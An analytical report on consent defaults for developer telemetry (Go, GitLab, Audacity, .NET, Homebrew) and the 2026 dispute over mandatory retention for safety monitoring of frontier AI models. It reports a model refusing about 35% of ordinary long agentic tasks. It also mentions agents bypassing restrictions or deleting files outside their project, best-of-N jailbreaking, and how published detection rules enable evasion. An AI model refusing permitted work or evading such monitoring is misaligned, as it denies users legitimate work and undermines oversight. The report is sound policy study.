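For years before their tools contained language models, developers argued about consent defaults for telemetry, the data a program sends its maker about its use and performance. Toolmakers tried different defaults and users objected in public, so the record gives some idea of how developers would react to safety monitoring.

The best-documented case involves Go, a programming language whose core team works at Google. In February 2023, Russ Cox, a member of that team, proposed adding telemetry, on by default, to the Go toolchain, the programs developers use to build and check Go code.

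Cox (2023), in *Transparent Telemetry for Open-Source Projects*, argued that bug reports and surveys miss faults that users don't recognise as faults. His example was a mistake the Go team made in early 2020 while preparing Go 1.14. It made Macs rebuild library files that Go supplied ready-made, and for some programs the rebuild needed Xcode, Apple's developer tools. Users without Xcode saw a box explaining how to install it and assumed that Go required it. Nobody reported the bug in three years. The team's tests missed it because they ran in the same modified environment as the build that caused it. A count of how often Go failed to find its ready-made files would have shown a failure rate of 100% on Macs.

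### How Cox's system would work

Cox (2023), in *The Design of Transparent Telemetry*, described a system with five parts: counting, configuration, reporting, publishing and opting out.

Go's programs count events on the developer's machine, using counters in a local file, and start a new file every week. To track the missing library files, for example, each build would increment one of 11 counters, depending on the share of files it failed to find. The file holds only totals, so nobody could use it to reconstruct the order in which a developer did things.

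The configuration is a public list of the graphs the Go team wants to draw and the counters each graph needs. Changes go through public review, and every counter must be listed by its full name. Cox explained this rule with a hypothetical mistake in which a programmer adds a counter for each package that a developer's code imports, some of which are private and have revealing names. The counters would increase locally but never leave the machine, because the server can't request everything that begins with "import" and nobody would list a stranger's private package by name.

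To decide whether to report, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 each week. If the number is 0.1 or higher, it does nothing more that week. Otherwise it downloads the configuration and sends the counters whose sampling rate is at least as high as the number it drew. Cox expected a typical machine to report less than once a year. The reports carry no user name, machine ID or IP address. A new installation sends nothing for at least a week, which gives its owner time to opt out.

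The server then publishes every report in full, so the Go team has no private advantage from collecting the data. Developers can also read an exact copy of anything their machine has sent. They can opt out with a single command, which also covers versions of Go installed later.

Cox wanted the system on by default because most users never change a setting, and he expected the few who opted in to be mostly experts. He also thought that toolmakers too often treat a ticked consent box as permission to collect far more than they need, whereas toolmakers without that consent have to collect little enough that few people will want to refuse. This is a good argument for designing telemetry as if it will be on by default, but a weaker one for turning it on, since a careful designer could collect just as little and still ask for consent.

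### The objections

Cox published the plan on 8 February and locked the Go project's public discussion two days later, after 506 comments. Many people objected to telemetry being on by default rather than to the data it would collect. One wrote that however sound the design was, what happened on their computer was none of the team's business until they chose to share it. Others doubted that an opt-out system would comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or said they didn't trust Google with any more information.

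A more careful objection came from a commenter who had full faith in the current Go team but pointed out that the policy on what to send could change. Once a compiler contacts a server, developers have to keep checking a policy they could otherwise ignore. In *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* (2023), Cox replied that adding intrusive telemetry would require someone to change the source code, get the change approved and release it, all in public view, whether or not harmless telemetry already existed. He is right about the steps, but developers would still have to watch for them.

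Cox described the feedback as mostly positive, but a participant named Weisz told The Register that reactions appeared mostly negative. Neither could really know what Go's few million users thought, because people who don't mind a default have little reason to join a long thread about it.

In a mailing-list reply, *Go and telemetry*, Cox argued that a single refusal makes almost no difference, but that if 99% of machines refuse, the team makes mistakes that leave Go worse for everyone, including those who refused. This makes telemetry a collective good that each user is tempted to let others supply. Cox also assumes that the people harmed by refusals use the same product as those who refuse.

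On 24 February, sixteen days after the first posts, Cox changed the design to opt-in. Several people had told him that this was the first telemetry system they would choose to turn on, but they would turn it off if it were on by default. Others worried about the published reports. If a company was known to be the only user of an obscure configuration, anyone could pick out its reports and learn which features it used. Cox couldn't think how an attacker would exploit this, but he didn't want to dismiss the concern.

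His other reason was that he had hoped other open-source projects would copy the design, and he feared that less careful ones would cite Go to justify turning their own telemetry on. Microsoft later took the step he had avoided, though it didn't cite his design. In *Microsoft build of Go Telemetry*, Adams (2025) announced that Microsoft's version of Go would send usage data by default from Go 1.25 onwards, unless the user set a variable to stop it. A reader asked how to check whether they had that version so they could avoid it.

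### Whether opt-in is more invasive

Cox called the opt-in design "fundamentally more invasive to any given installation". The claim rests on a sampling calculation. To estimate what share of machines have some property, to within a margin *e*, the number of random reports needed is at most

n = z² / (4e²)

where *z* is 2.576 for 99% confidence. With a margin of one percentage point, this gives about 16,600, and Cox worked with a round figure of 16,000 reports a week. The number hardly depends on how many machines exist. If a million machines take part, each needs to report in only 1.6% of weeks. If 100,000 take part, each has to report in 16% of weeks, or about once every month and a half.

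Cox said he would be happy with 10% of users opting in and thrilled with 20%, though he had heard that typical rates could be as low as a few percent. For an estimated three million installations, the burden on each participant would be:

| Machines taking part | Share of weeks in which each reports | Reports per machine per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | Less than 1 |
| 300,000 (10% opt in) | 5.3% | About 3 |
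| 100,000 | 16% | About 8 |
| 30,000 (1% opt in) | 53% | About 28 |

The arithmetic is correct, but it holds the accuracy fixed. With 100,000 participants, the Go team could have kept the 1.6% rate, received 1,600 reports a week and accepted a margin of about three percentage points. That would still be accurate enough to distinguish a feature that half of developers use from one that hardly anyone uses. Under opt-in, a team has to either collect reports from each participant more often or accept less accurate estimates, and Cox's conclusion follows only if the team rules out the second option.

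Every row also has the same total of 16,000 reports. Under opt-in, they come from fewer machines, each reporting more often, and all of those machines belong to people who agreed. Someone who would have objected but never noticed an opt-out notice sends nothing. Whether that is better overall depends on how much an unwanted report matters compared with several welcome ones, which sampling theory can't determine.

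Cox understated one part of the claim. Under the original design, a company's machines would rarely be in a given week's sample, so an observer looking for its unusual configuration would usually find nothing. If a small group reports often, the same configuration appears repeatedly, and an observer could probably link the reports even though they carry no ID.

### What Go shipped

The project accepted the opt-in design in April 2023. It first released telemetry that October in gopls, which gives code editors features such as completion for Go code. According to The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond*, about 100 users turned on uploading. With so few reports, the margin of error in Cox's calculation is about 13 percentage points. Almost none of the data came from Windows.

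The team then added a prompt to the Go extension for VS Code, a popular editor. By the time of the blog post in 2024, it had shown the prompt to 5% of the extension's users, and the sample had grown to about 1,800 participants a week, or 0.06% of three million. If all 1,800 had come through the prompt and the other 95% of users responded at the same rate, the total would be 36,000, or a little over 1%. This rough estimate is well below 10%.

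The Go team doesn't know what share of people agree to telemetry when asked. In August 2024, Go developer findleyr (2024) proposed counting how many accept the prompt, but noted that the team couldn't know how many decline. Reporting a refusal would mean sending telemetry without the user's consent.

The prompt also replaced one skewed sample with another. The early volunteers read release notes, while the prompted ones were disproportionately VS Code users. Cox had predicted both biases. He had also written that if 10,000 visible machines all work properly, a problem affecting even 5% of machines is very unlikely. The missing Windows data shows how that rule could fail, since a fault that occurred only on Windows could have affected far more than 5% of machines and barely appeared among the first hundred volunteers.

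Even so, the data was useful almost immediately. The developers of gopls had added checks for conditions they believed impossible, and had rarely seen one fail in testing. Once random VS Code users began reporting, many of the checks failed. Each report included a stack trace (a list of the functions running at that point), which was often enough to reproduce and fix the fault. Many of the bugs were small, such as a missing cross-reference or a slightly wrong completion. According to the Go Blog, users may find such things annoying but wouldn't bother to report them. A crash counter added later revealed two bugs when only a handful of participants were running a version that could send its data.

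A tiny opt-in sample worked well for finding unknown faults but gave poor estimates of how common anything was, roughly as expected from the arithmetic for rare misbehaviour. It could find only faults that tripped a check a developer had written in advance.

Go's public charts for the week of 5 to 11 November 2026 cover seven programs. Gopls began with a few basic measures and now has 22 charts, including several on AI agents' use of it. The commenter who expected the policy to change was right that collection would grow, but it grew through public proposals like findleyr's, and the charts still show only counts of things like versions, settings and commands.

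According to the site, participants should also expect an upload about once a week. Under the original opt-out plan, a typical machine would have reported less than once a year. Volunteers' machines therefore report about 60 times as often, which bears out Cox's prediction about invasiveness. Everyone else's counters stay on their own machines, and one command turns off local counting too.

### GitLab, Audacity, .NET and Homebrew

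Other toolmakers had been through similar disputes with less careful designs.

| Tool | Data | Default | Main objections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (2019) | How people use the web interface | On, unless the browser sends a "Do Not Track" signal | Outside recipient, forced acceptance, user identity | Withdrawn the next day |
| Audacity (2021) | Sessions, errors, use of effects and file formats | Off | Google and Yandex as recipients, distrust of a new owner | Dropped in favour of error reports the user approves |
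| .NET command line | Usage data, with a hashed hardware address | On | Possible collection before the user can refuse | Still on, but off in Red Hat's version |
| Homebrew | Packages installed, build errors | On, after a notice | Google as recipient, data sent to the United States | Still on, with the data on Homebrew's own server |
| Go (2023) | Weekly totals with no ID | On, as first proposed | The default itself, distrust of Google | Off |

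GitLab is a service where teams store and review code. Its *Update on free software and telemetry* (2019) announced that GitLab's paid and hosted products would run scripts that track how people use the site, and that some of these scripts would send data to Pendo, an outside analytics firm. Customers who run GitLab on their own servers would get the scripts too. *Important Updates to our Terms of Service and Telemetry Services*, an email from GitLab to users, added that GitLab.com would block their access until they accepted new terms. The block also covered the API.

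Yorick Peterse, a developer at GitLab, objected that automated programs can't accept terms of service. He also warned, as quoted in The Register's *GitLab pulls U-turn on plan to crank up usage telemetry* (2019), that many customers couldn't use GitLab at all if it tracked installations on their own premises. GitLab reversed the plan a day after the email. Its chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, apologised for not consulting users and promised never to send usage data from its products to a third-party analytics service.

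The promise covered who would receive the data, but not whether collection would be on by default. In 2025 GitLab announced that version 18.0 would collect individual events, such as the creation of an issue, from customers' own servers unless an administrator turned this off. According to GitLab (2025), the events contain no source code, identify users only by pseudonyms and go directly to GitLab. Administrators could opt out in the previous version, before any collection began. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, did so. Wikimedia's *Disable GitLab 18.0 data collection* contains only one sentence of argument: "Seems like something we should disable." The person who wrote it had happened to see the notice while logging in as an administrator.

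Telemetry can still provoke objections when it is opt-in, as it did with Audacity, a free audio editor. About a week after the Muse Group took over the project in 2021, a developer submitted code for telemetry that was off by default. According to BornCity's *Audacity and its telemetry*, the data sent to Google Analytics and the Russian service Yandex Metrica would have included a random ID stored on the user's machine. Both services also record IP addresses. The submission drew more than 3,300 downvotes, according to Amolith's *Audacity and the telemetry pull request*. ZDNet's *Audacity reverses course on plans to add opt-in telemetry after outcry* quotes Martin Keary of Muse: "We assumed that making [telemetry] opt-in would allay privacy concerns". Keary dropped the plan. Instead, after a crash or serious error, Audacity would show a dialog that explained the problem and offered to send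 a report to the developers' own server.

Microsoft's command-line tools for .NET, its software development platform, collect telemetry by default. The first time someone runs a command, a notice appears that names a variable for turning collection off. dgl.cx's *Microsoft .NET SDK is violating the GDPR, object now* (2020) complained that some data might already have been sent by the time the notice appeared. The page includes a letter that users can send to ask Microsoft to restrict further use of their data. Microsoft labels each machine's records with a hash of the machine's hardware address, which is a code computed from the address and hard to reverse. The letter has to include the address itself so that Microsoft can compute the hash and find the matching records. Hashing therefore doesn't make the records anonymous to anyone who knows, or can guess, the address.

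Software distributors can also change a default. Red Hat's *Customer privacy* states that the company turns this telemetry off in its version of .NET because it doesn't recommend sending customer data to anyone without explicit permission. Customers who want it on must set the opt-out variable to 0, a double negative that could easily lead them to choose the wrong setting.

Homebrew, a program for installing other software on a Mac, kept its analytics on by default but changed where the data goes. It used to send the data to Google with a user ID attached, as The Mac Observer's *macOS* describes. Homebrew (2023) announced that it was moving to its own server, which stores neither an ID nor an IP address. It asked people who had turned analytics off because of Google to turn them back on, and gave them a separate switch that blocked only the part still going to Google. In a later release,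 Homebrew (2023) reported that it had destroyed all the Google data. Homebrew's *Anonymous Analytics* says that the software still shows a notice before it sends anything, so that a user can refuse first. This avoids the fault that dgl.cx found in .NET.

### New defaults for training on coding sessions

In AI coding tools, the sharper change in 2025 and 2026 was to the default for training models on users' sessions. This training uses the content of the sessions, not just usage counts.

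Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a setting for training on user data from its Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions on those accounts. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to decide. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. heise online's *Opt-out required* described it as a change users had to object to, and noted that not training on such data had previously set Anthropic apart from its competitors. Both descriptions could fit a pop-up that requires an answer but has the switch already on, which wouldn't be an active choice.

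The setting also combines two purposes. Anthropic told users that taking part would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and improve Claude's coding. A developer who wants to help catch scams but doesn't want to train a commercial model can't agree to one without the other, so Anthropic can't tell from a refusal alone which purpose they objected to.

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, went further with its coding assistant Copilot. The company's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 25 March, gave users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans 30 days' notice that GitHub would train AI models on their sessions unless they opted out. Until then, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), GitHub had clearly stated that it didn't use data from any plan for training.

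GitHub kept the opt-outs of users who had earlier refused to let it collect data for product improvement. But it treated users who had never changed that setting as willing to have their code used to train models, a purpose that didn't exist when they last had reason to check the setting. If leaving a setting unchanged is weak evidence of consent to its original purpose, it is even weaker evidence of consent to one added later.

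The material listed in GitHub's announcement includes prompts, code around the cursor, file names, repository structure and the suggestions a user accepts. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored copy, but code that Copilot processes in a private repository can be used for training unless the user has opted out. A developer who read only the first part could easily conclude that private code is never used for training. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers, and a user's opt-out applies to both companies.

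GitHub justified the change partly by saying it matched "established industry practices". Cox had feared roughly this use of precedent. Each company that turns such a setting on by default makes it look more ordinary for the next company to do the same, whether or not the data is comparable.

Both companies exempted business customers. GitHub excluded its Business and Enterprise plans because separate data protection agreements govern them, and Anthropic did not change its commercial terms. The training data will therefore come mainly from individuals, whose work may differ from that of large companies. Some of them will still be working on an employer's code. In response, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) prohibits using a personal Copilot plan on the university's code unless the user has first turned training off and received written approval.

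Telemetry in command-line agents has followed the older .NET pattern, with collection on by default and a variable to turn it off. In August 2025, Claude Code sent its operational metrics to an outside service called Statsig, according to Anthropic's documentation at the time. By May 2026, Anthropic listed itself as the recipient, though error reports still went to Sentry. A less visible change affected people who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Metrics are normally off for them, but from version 2.1.126, they are on if the platform hosting Claude Code sets a variable to indicate that it manages the connection.

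### What provoked users

The default alone is a poor guide to how these disputes ended. Audacity's developers had to drop their telemetry even though it was off by default, while Homebrew and .NET kept theirs on by default. Cox pointed out that VS Code records far more than he proposed to, and that 74% of developers in a 2022 survey used it anyway. Some of them presumably accept the telemetry, while others put up with it because they like the editor.

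Users repeatedly objected to sending data to third parties, and toolmakers conceded this point most readily. GitLab promised not to send data to third parties, Audacity moved its error reports to its own server, and Homebrew stopped sending data to Google. Toolmakers give up relatively little this way because they still get the data. The same concession means less from a provider of AI agents, which has to receive prompts to answer them. Its customers are more likely to object to what it keeps, as they did in the 2026 retention dispute.

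Identifiers were another recurring complaint, but they are hard to give up entirely because they let a company count users, follow a fault over time, and find and delete one person's records. Cox's reports had no identifiers, and one commenter asked how the Go team would find and remove false data if someone flooded the server with it. Without a stored address or ID, there is no obvious way to pick out one sender's reports.

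Timing mattered too, because most of these companies changed the terms of a tool that people had already built into their work. GitLab's customers had automated programs that would have stopped, and switching to another service would have taken them much longer than a day. Someone choosing a new tool can weigh its telemetry along with everything else, but an existing user who dislikes the new terms has to accept them, find the opt-out setting or leave.

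Distrust of Muse, Audacity's owner, made all of this worse. In July 2021, two months after the telemetry row, Audacity published a privacy notice that mentioned data "necessary for law enforcement", and news sites called the program spyware. Corbet (2021), in *Another misstep for Audacity*, reported that the program would collect an IP address, the operating system version and the type of processor, and that people who read the code found it harmless. He blamed the reaction partly on the internet's habit of overreacting, but also on Muse's earlier handling of the project, which had led users to assume the worst about everything it did. A reader replied that people had dismissed similar alarm about the new owners of Freenode, a chat network, shortly before it collapsed. Users may be wrong about the data a program sends today and still have good reason to worry about its owner.

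These cases became known because people protested, so they can't be used to estimate how often telemetry causes protests. GitLab's 2025 change and Microsoft's version of Go would be easy to miss in a list of controversies, and there are probably many more like them.

### Where the comparison with safety monitoring breaks down

Telemetry like Go's can count only what its designers anticipated. Its reports contain only text the server already has, which keeps private names out. Monitoring agents requires text that nobody anticipated, such as an instruction the agent misread or a command it invented to get around a restriction. Claude Code's metrics leave out code and file paths, but when a developer agrees to share a transcript, the tool redacts only known patterns of API keys and tokens and uploads the rest of the conversation, including source code, unchanged.

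Counters could still do a little safety monitoring. Suppose a program on the developer's machine recognised when an agent had deleted files outside its project, and added one to a weekly total. With 16,000 reports a week, each covering 20 sessions, the provider would have counts from 320,000 sessions, just enough for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one session in 100,000. With Go's 1,800 participants, reaching that 95% chance would take a little over eight weeks. But the provider would then have only a count of one. It couldn't tell whether the deletion was real or a false alarm, or find out what had led to it, and it would miss any behaviour that nobody had thought to count.

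Cox's claim about invasiveness applies only to some kinds of monitoring. A provider with a million sessions a week would need to sample 4,800 of them to measure a 2% misbehaviour rate. That is about 0.5% of monitored sessions at 90% coverage but 16% at 3% coverage, so opt-in does mean sampling each volunteer's sessions more often. A monitor meant to stop each harmful action checks every session it covers, so adding more users doesn't reduce how much each user is monitored.

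It also matters who a refusal harms. A Go developer who turns telemetry off makes the language very slightly worse for its users, while someone who hides an attack from a monitor harms the target, who may never have used the tool and has no setting to change. A misuser could also send false counts if the provider relied on a program running on the misuser's machine.

Honest users also have more at stake. Safety monitoring can get a person's account closed, sometimes by mistake, while Go's reports can't lead to a ban because they don't identify anyone. Detecting misuse across several requests depends on the identifiers that Cox left out of those reports. Developers who objected to anonymous counts of compiler errors will probably object more strongly to safety monitoring. But protecting others is a stronger purpose, and it might persuade some people who saw no reason to help a company plan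 its features. The telemetry disputes didn't test this, because none of those toolmakers was asking for data to protect anybody outside the product. Anthropic gave fighting scams and abuse as a reason for its 2025 training setting, but users couldn't agree to that purpose alone.

Cox answered distrust by publishing the code, the list of counters and every report. An AI provider can't publish its customers' transcripts, and if it published its detection rules, people misusing the tool could work around them. It would have to earn trust in other ways, such as outside audits or designs that prevent it from accessing the content.

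## The 2026 dispute over mandatory retention for the most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and announced that it would retain all prompts and responses for 30 days. Business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements had to accept this or do without the new models. In most of the telemetry disputes, users could refuse to send data and still keep the tool.

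Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Only approved partners can use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 is on general sale with extra safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. The rule applied to what Anthropic calls "covered models", which are these two and any later model it considered similarly capable.

### Who the rule affected

Most users noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their data. According to Anthropic, this included everyone on its consumer plans and companies using Claude's chat app through an enterprise plan. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention for the API or Claude Code, or for Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

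These organisations kept ZDR for older models. On Anthropic's API, a company could turn retention on in one workspace, a separately managed part of its account, and leave it off in the others. On Microsoft's cloud, the company needed a separate subscription to do this. A bank could therefore try Fable 5 on routine work, but not on the confidential work it had wanted ZDR for.

Even in June, Anthropic didn't hold all of the retained data. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's agent platform, the data stayed in the cloud environment where they already used Claude.

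Anthropic also promised in June that employees could see a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. The reviewers' software would block copying, exporting and downloading. Eligible organisations could add their own encryption keys and receive logs of each access.

By December the wording was looser. Anthropic now lists a flag for "potential harm" as one example of what can lead to human review, and has dropped the word "serious". In June, data was exempt from deletion after 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it. The first exception now covers anything the automated systems have flagged. Anthropic has also removed the sentence about copying and exporting. These may only be edits to the text that leave the controls unchanged, but a customer that accepted retention because of the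 June text now has a weaker promise.

Anthropic's main reason for the rule was that some attacks show up only across many requests. One of its examples was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* quotes another reason from the launch announcement, that the data would help Anthropic "identify and reduce false positives".

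Honest customers had some interest in that. In a test described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of long agentic tasks, treating ordinary science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions were affected in normal use, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

Anthropic has never explained why it needs 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company argues only for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time". Thirty days was already the usual limit for ordinary API data, so Anthropic may have extended its existing practice to customers who had been exempt.

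### Firms that held back

The first prominent objection came from Microsoft, which sells Anthropic's models. On 10 June, the day after the launch, news outlets reported that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Fable 5. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* says the restriction applied while legal and compliance staff reviewed how Anthropic would handle the data. Microsoft was worried about employees sharing confidential information with the model.

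Microsoft kept selling Fable 5 to its own customers through GitHub Copilot and its Foundry platform, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. This can be consistent with restricting employees' use, because a reseller can leave each buyer to judge the risk to its own secrets. But Microsoft also told employees to use its own alternatives, so it had a commercial reason to be cautious about a competitor's model. The restriction is good evidence that the rule caused trouble for a large company's lawyers, but weaker evidence that they found it unacceptable.

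The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning on Fable 5. The tests depend on keeping some of the questions private, so the foundation requires a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with every provider whose models it tests. It said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

A score for Fable 5 did appear later, in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, which compares it with a newer Anthropic model on an ARC benchmark. The refusal seems to have only delayed testing. Even a delay harms safety somewhat, since independent tests are one of the ways outsiders learn what a new model can do, and they are most useful just after its release.

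Banks, hospitals and law firms objected for more practical reasons. In its later account of these conversations, Anthropic wrote that companies "generally understood" why it wanted to retain data but often couldn't easily agree to it. A firm that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts with them. It also has to meet internal rules on how the data is stored and audited. Some firms work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and those rules would exclude Anthropic's reviewers.

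Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, goes further and says that storing the data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR, but doesn't name a company whose lawyers reached that conclusion. Anthropic's account of slow and expensive paperwork is probably closer to what most firms faced, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the problem as an inconvenience.

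Stored data can also end up with people whom neither company chose. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that a court in the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers, because it had never kept their data. In June, the technology advisory firm Forrester warned that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become "adjacent concepts". A promise about how Anthropic's own staff will behave does little to address this concern.

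According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. Nobody has published figures, so it's hard to say how much the rule cost Anthropic or how many ZDR customers accepted retention without complaint.

### Anthropic's prediction and OpenAI's answer

In its risk report of 14 August, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It still called the rule "essential" for stopping attacks that span several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the passage. ai.rud.is predicted that highly regulated customers would start leaving.

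OpenAI did not follow. Five days later, on 19 August, it announced that eligible business customers could keep ZDR for its frontier models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, its system for running automated checks on content that stays under the customer's control. OpenAI said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had forced customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, clearly referring to Anthropic.

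OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checking one request at a time was no longer enough, but competed over who would hold the data and who could read it. At that point it had a preview running with early customers, and it promised a rollout and a technical paper for September.

The next day, a source told Reuters that Anthropic would still require 30 days' retention but would let businesses keep the data on their own cloud infrastructure. The source said the change had been in development for months, with more than 100 customers involved. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the outline on X. As quoted by The Stack, he wrote of OpenAI: "It looks like we've arrived at both the same conclusion - and the same solution."

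Anthropic formally announced the system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, together with a new model, Fable 5.1. The customer stores the monitoring data, Anthropic's automated systems scan it, and any flags go to the customer's own staff. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

*Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) dates the start of the rollout to Monday 23 November. Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a public beta on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft Foundry customers were still waiting for it.

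### The position in December

In December, 30-day retention was still the default, although several headlines had described the September announcement as the end of mandatory retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it added on 9 November, and gives 30 days as the minimum retention period. Only customers that Anthropic considers eligible have other terms.

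| Customer | Fable 5 in June | Fable models in December |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Anthropic keeps the content | No change |
| Businesses without ZDR | Anthropic or the cloud company keeps the content | No change, but they can apply to store it themselves |
| Businesses with ZDR that Anthropic has not approved for an exemption | Must accept 30-day retention to use the model | No change, but they can apply |
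| Businesses that Anthropic has approved | Must accept 30-day retention to use the model | Temporary ZDR, then storage under their own control |

The temporary zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement covers a company's own internal applications. Some companies with products built on Claude may also offer it to their business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. Its usage rules and real-time classifiers still apply under ZDR.

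According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, applying to the new system doesn't guarantee admission. In the terms from the start of this report, monitoring is still mandatory, but customers can now be approved for an exemption from one part of it. They can ask to hold the data themselves, but not for the automated checks to stop.

### What large customers won

Help Net Security argues that the customers had only ever objected to who did the reviewing. The system they accepted in September fits that account. Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, said it gave the bank "exactly what we asked for", meaning logs in an environment the bank manages, under its own keys, with Anthropic running the detection.

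The arrangement may fit less well for companies that weren't consulted. Anthropic says it consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Eight members of a security group that includes the largest American banks helped define who would hold the data and when a person could look at it. Help Net Security notes that these were self-selected large buyers, not a survey of the market. Companies that objected to any scanning of their content had little reason to spend months helping to design it.

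The concession also suits larger organisations better. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer. They also need people who can investigate alerts. A bank already has a security team watching for insider threats, but a ten-person law firm may have nobody who can tell whether heavy usage comes from a stolen key or a busy week.

Consumers gained no new control over their data from the dispute. Their conversations were already subject to retention before June, and Anthropic hasn't offered to let them hold their own data. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) controls also exclude ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

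There are reasons to treat companies differently from individuals. A hospital owes confidentiality to patients who never chose Claude, and few individuals have a cloud account where they could keep encrypted logs. But a self-employed lawyer on a consumer plan owes clients the same confidentiality as a large firm does. The main differences are that the lawyer pays much less and has nobody to negotiate for them. The outcome therefore reflects bargaining power at least as much as the sensitivity of the data.

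### What competition did to the rule

Anthropic's remark about competitors describes a common problem. When only one leading provider requires retention, it loses customers who dislike the rule, and its monitoring no longer covers them. Those customers would have nowhere better to go if every leading provider required retention. Each provider therefore has a reason to wait for the others to go first, even if all of them think the rule is worthwhile.

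On one reading, this happened to Anthropic's rule. The company called retention essential on 14 August, OpenAI declined to follow on 19 August, and by 1 September Anthropic was offering ZDR again. At the same time, it cut by 75% the price of having a model reread material it had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* described retention and price together as the big win for customers. Willing called the change a reversal and noted that it followed OpenAI's announcement.

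The temporary ZDR is the best evidence for this reading. The rule applied without exemptions for 12 weeks, from 9 June to 1 September. Then, for almost 12 more weeks, eligible customers could use the same class of model before their replacement system began to roll out. During those weeks Anthropic couldn't review the text of their earlier requests, a capability it had called essential less than three weeks before the exemption began. Either Anthropic accepted a real gap to keep these customers, or it overstated the capability's importance in August.

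The other reading is that customers and competitors pushed Anthropic towards a better design. The timing gives this some support. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, including the country's most cautious banks, and is unlikely to have done so in the 13 days between OpenAI's announcement and its own. Reuters' source said the work had taken months. The source may have had reason to make the change look planned, but Help Net Security also reports that the banks' security chiefs spent months on it.

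Anthropic also kept the main safety requirement. It still requires data to be retained for 30 days and scans it for patterns across requests. The August statement, as Axios quotes it, does not say that Anthropic itself has to hold the data. Although the two companies were competing, neither offered a frontier model with no safety monitoring, perhaps because both believed it would be dangerous, or because neither thought large customers were asking for it.

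Both readings can be partly right. Pressure from regulated customers probably led to the new design, which Anthropic was already working on before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's move seems to better explain when Anthropic announced the design and why it was willing to waive retention in the meantime. Anthropic hasn't said when it decided on the waiver, so this is only an inference from the dates.

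Whether the new design is safer depends on where customers would otherwise have gone. Suppose 100 companies have zero data retention (ZDR), each with the same amount of misuse hidden in its traffic. Under the strict rule, 40 accept retention and the provider properly handles 80% of their misuse, leaving the equivalent of eight companies' misuse unaddressed among those 40. If customers hold the data, 90 accept, but their own staff must handle the flags.

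If the companies that stay away use an equally capable rival that checks only single requests, and such checks miss this kind of misuse, the strict rule leaves 68 companies' worth of misuse unaddressed, eight at the provider and 60 at the rival. The customer-held design does better if customers address more than about 36% of the misuse in their own traffic. But if the companies that stay away keep using older models that are too weak to do the same damage, the strict rule leaves only eight companies' worth, and customers would have to address 91% to match it.

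These numbers are invented, but they show why a competitor's policy matters to the safety case as well as to revenue. Once OpenAI had promised ZDR for models of similar strength, a company that refused Anthropic's terms could use those instead. That made a strict rule less useful than if Anthropic's models had been far ahead. A rule binding on every provider could have kept more misuse under monitoring, but it would have removed much of the pressure to find a design that banks and hospitals could accept.

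Anthropic could settle some of this by publishing how many ZDR customers turned retention on between June and September, and how many cases of misuse it found in their traffic. If few customers turned it on, that would suggest the strict rule protected fewer people than it seemed to. If Anthropic found many cases of misuse, the weeks of temporary ZDR would look much more harmful.

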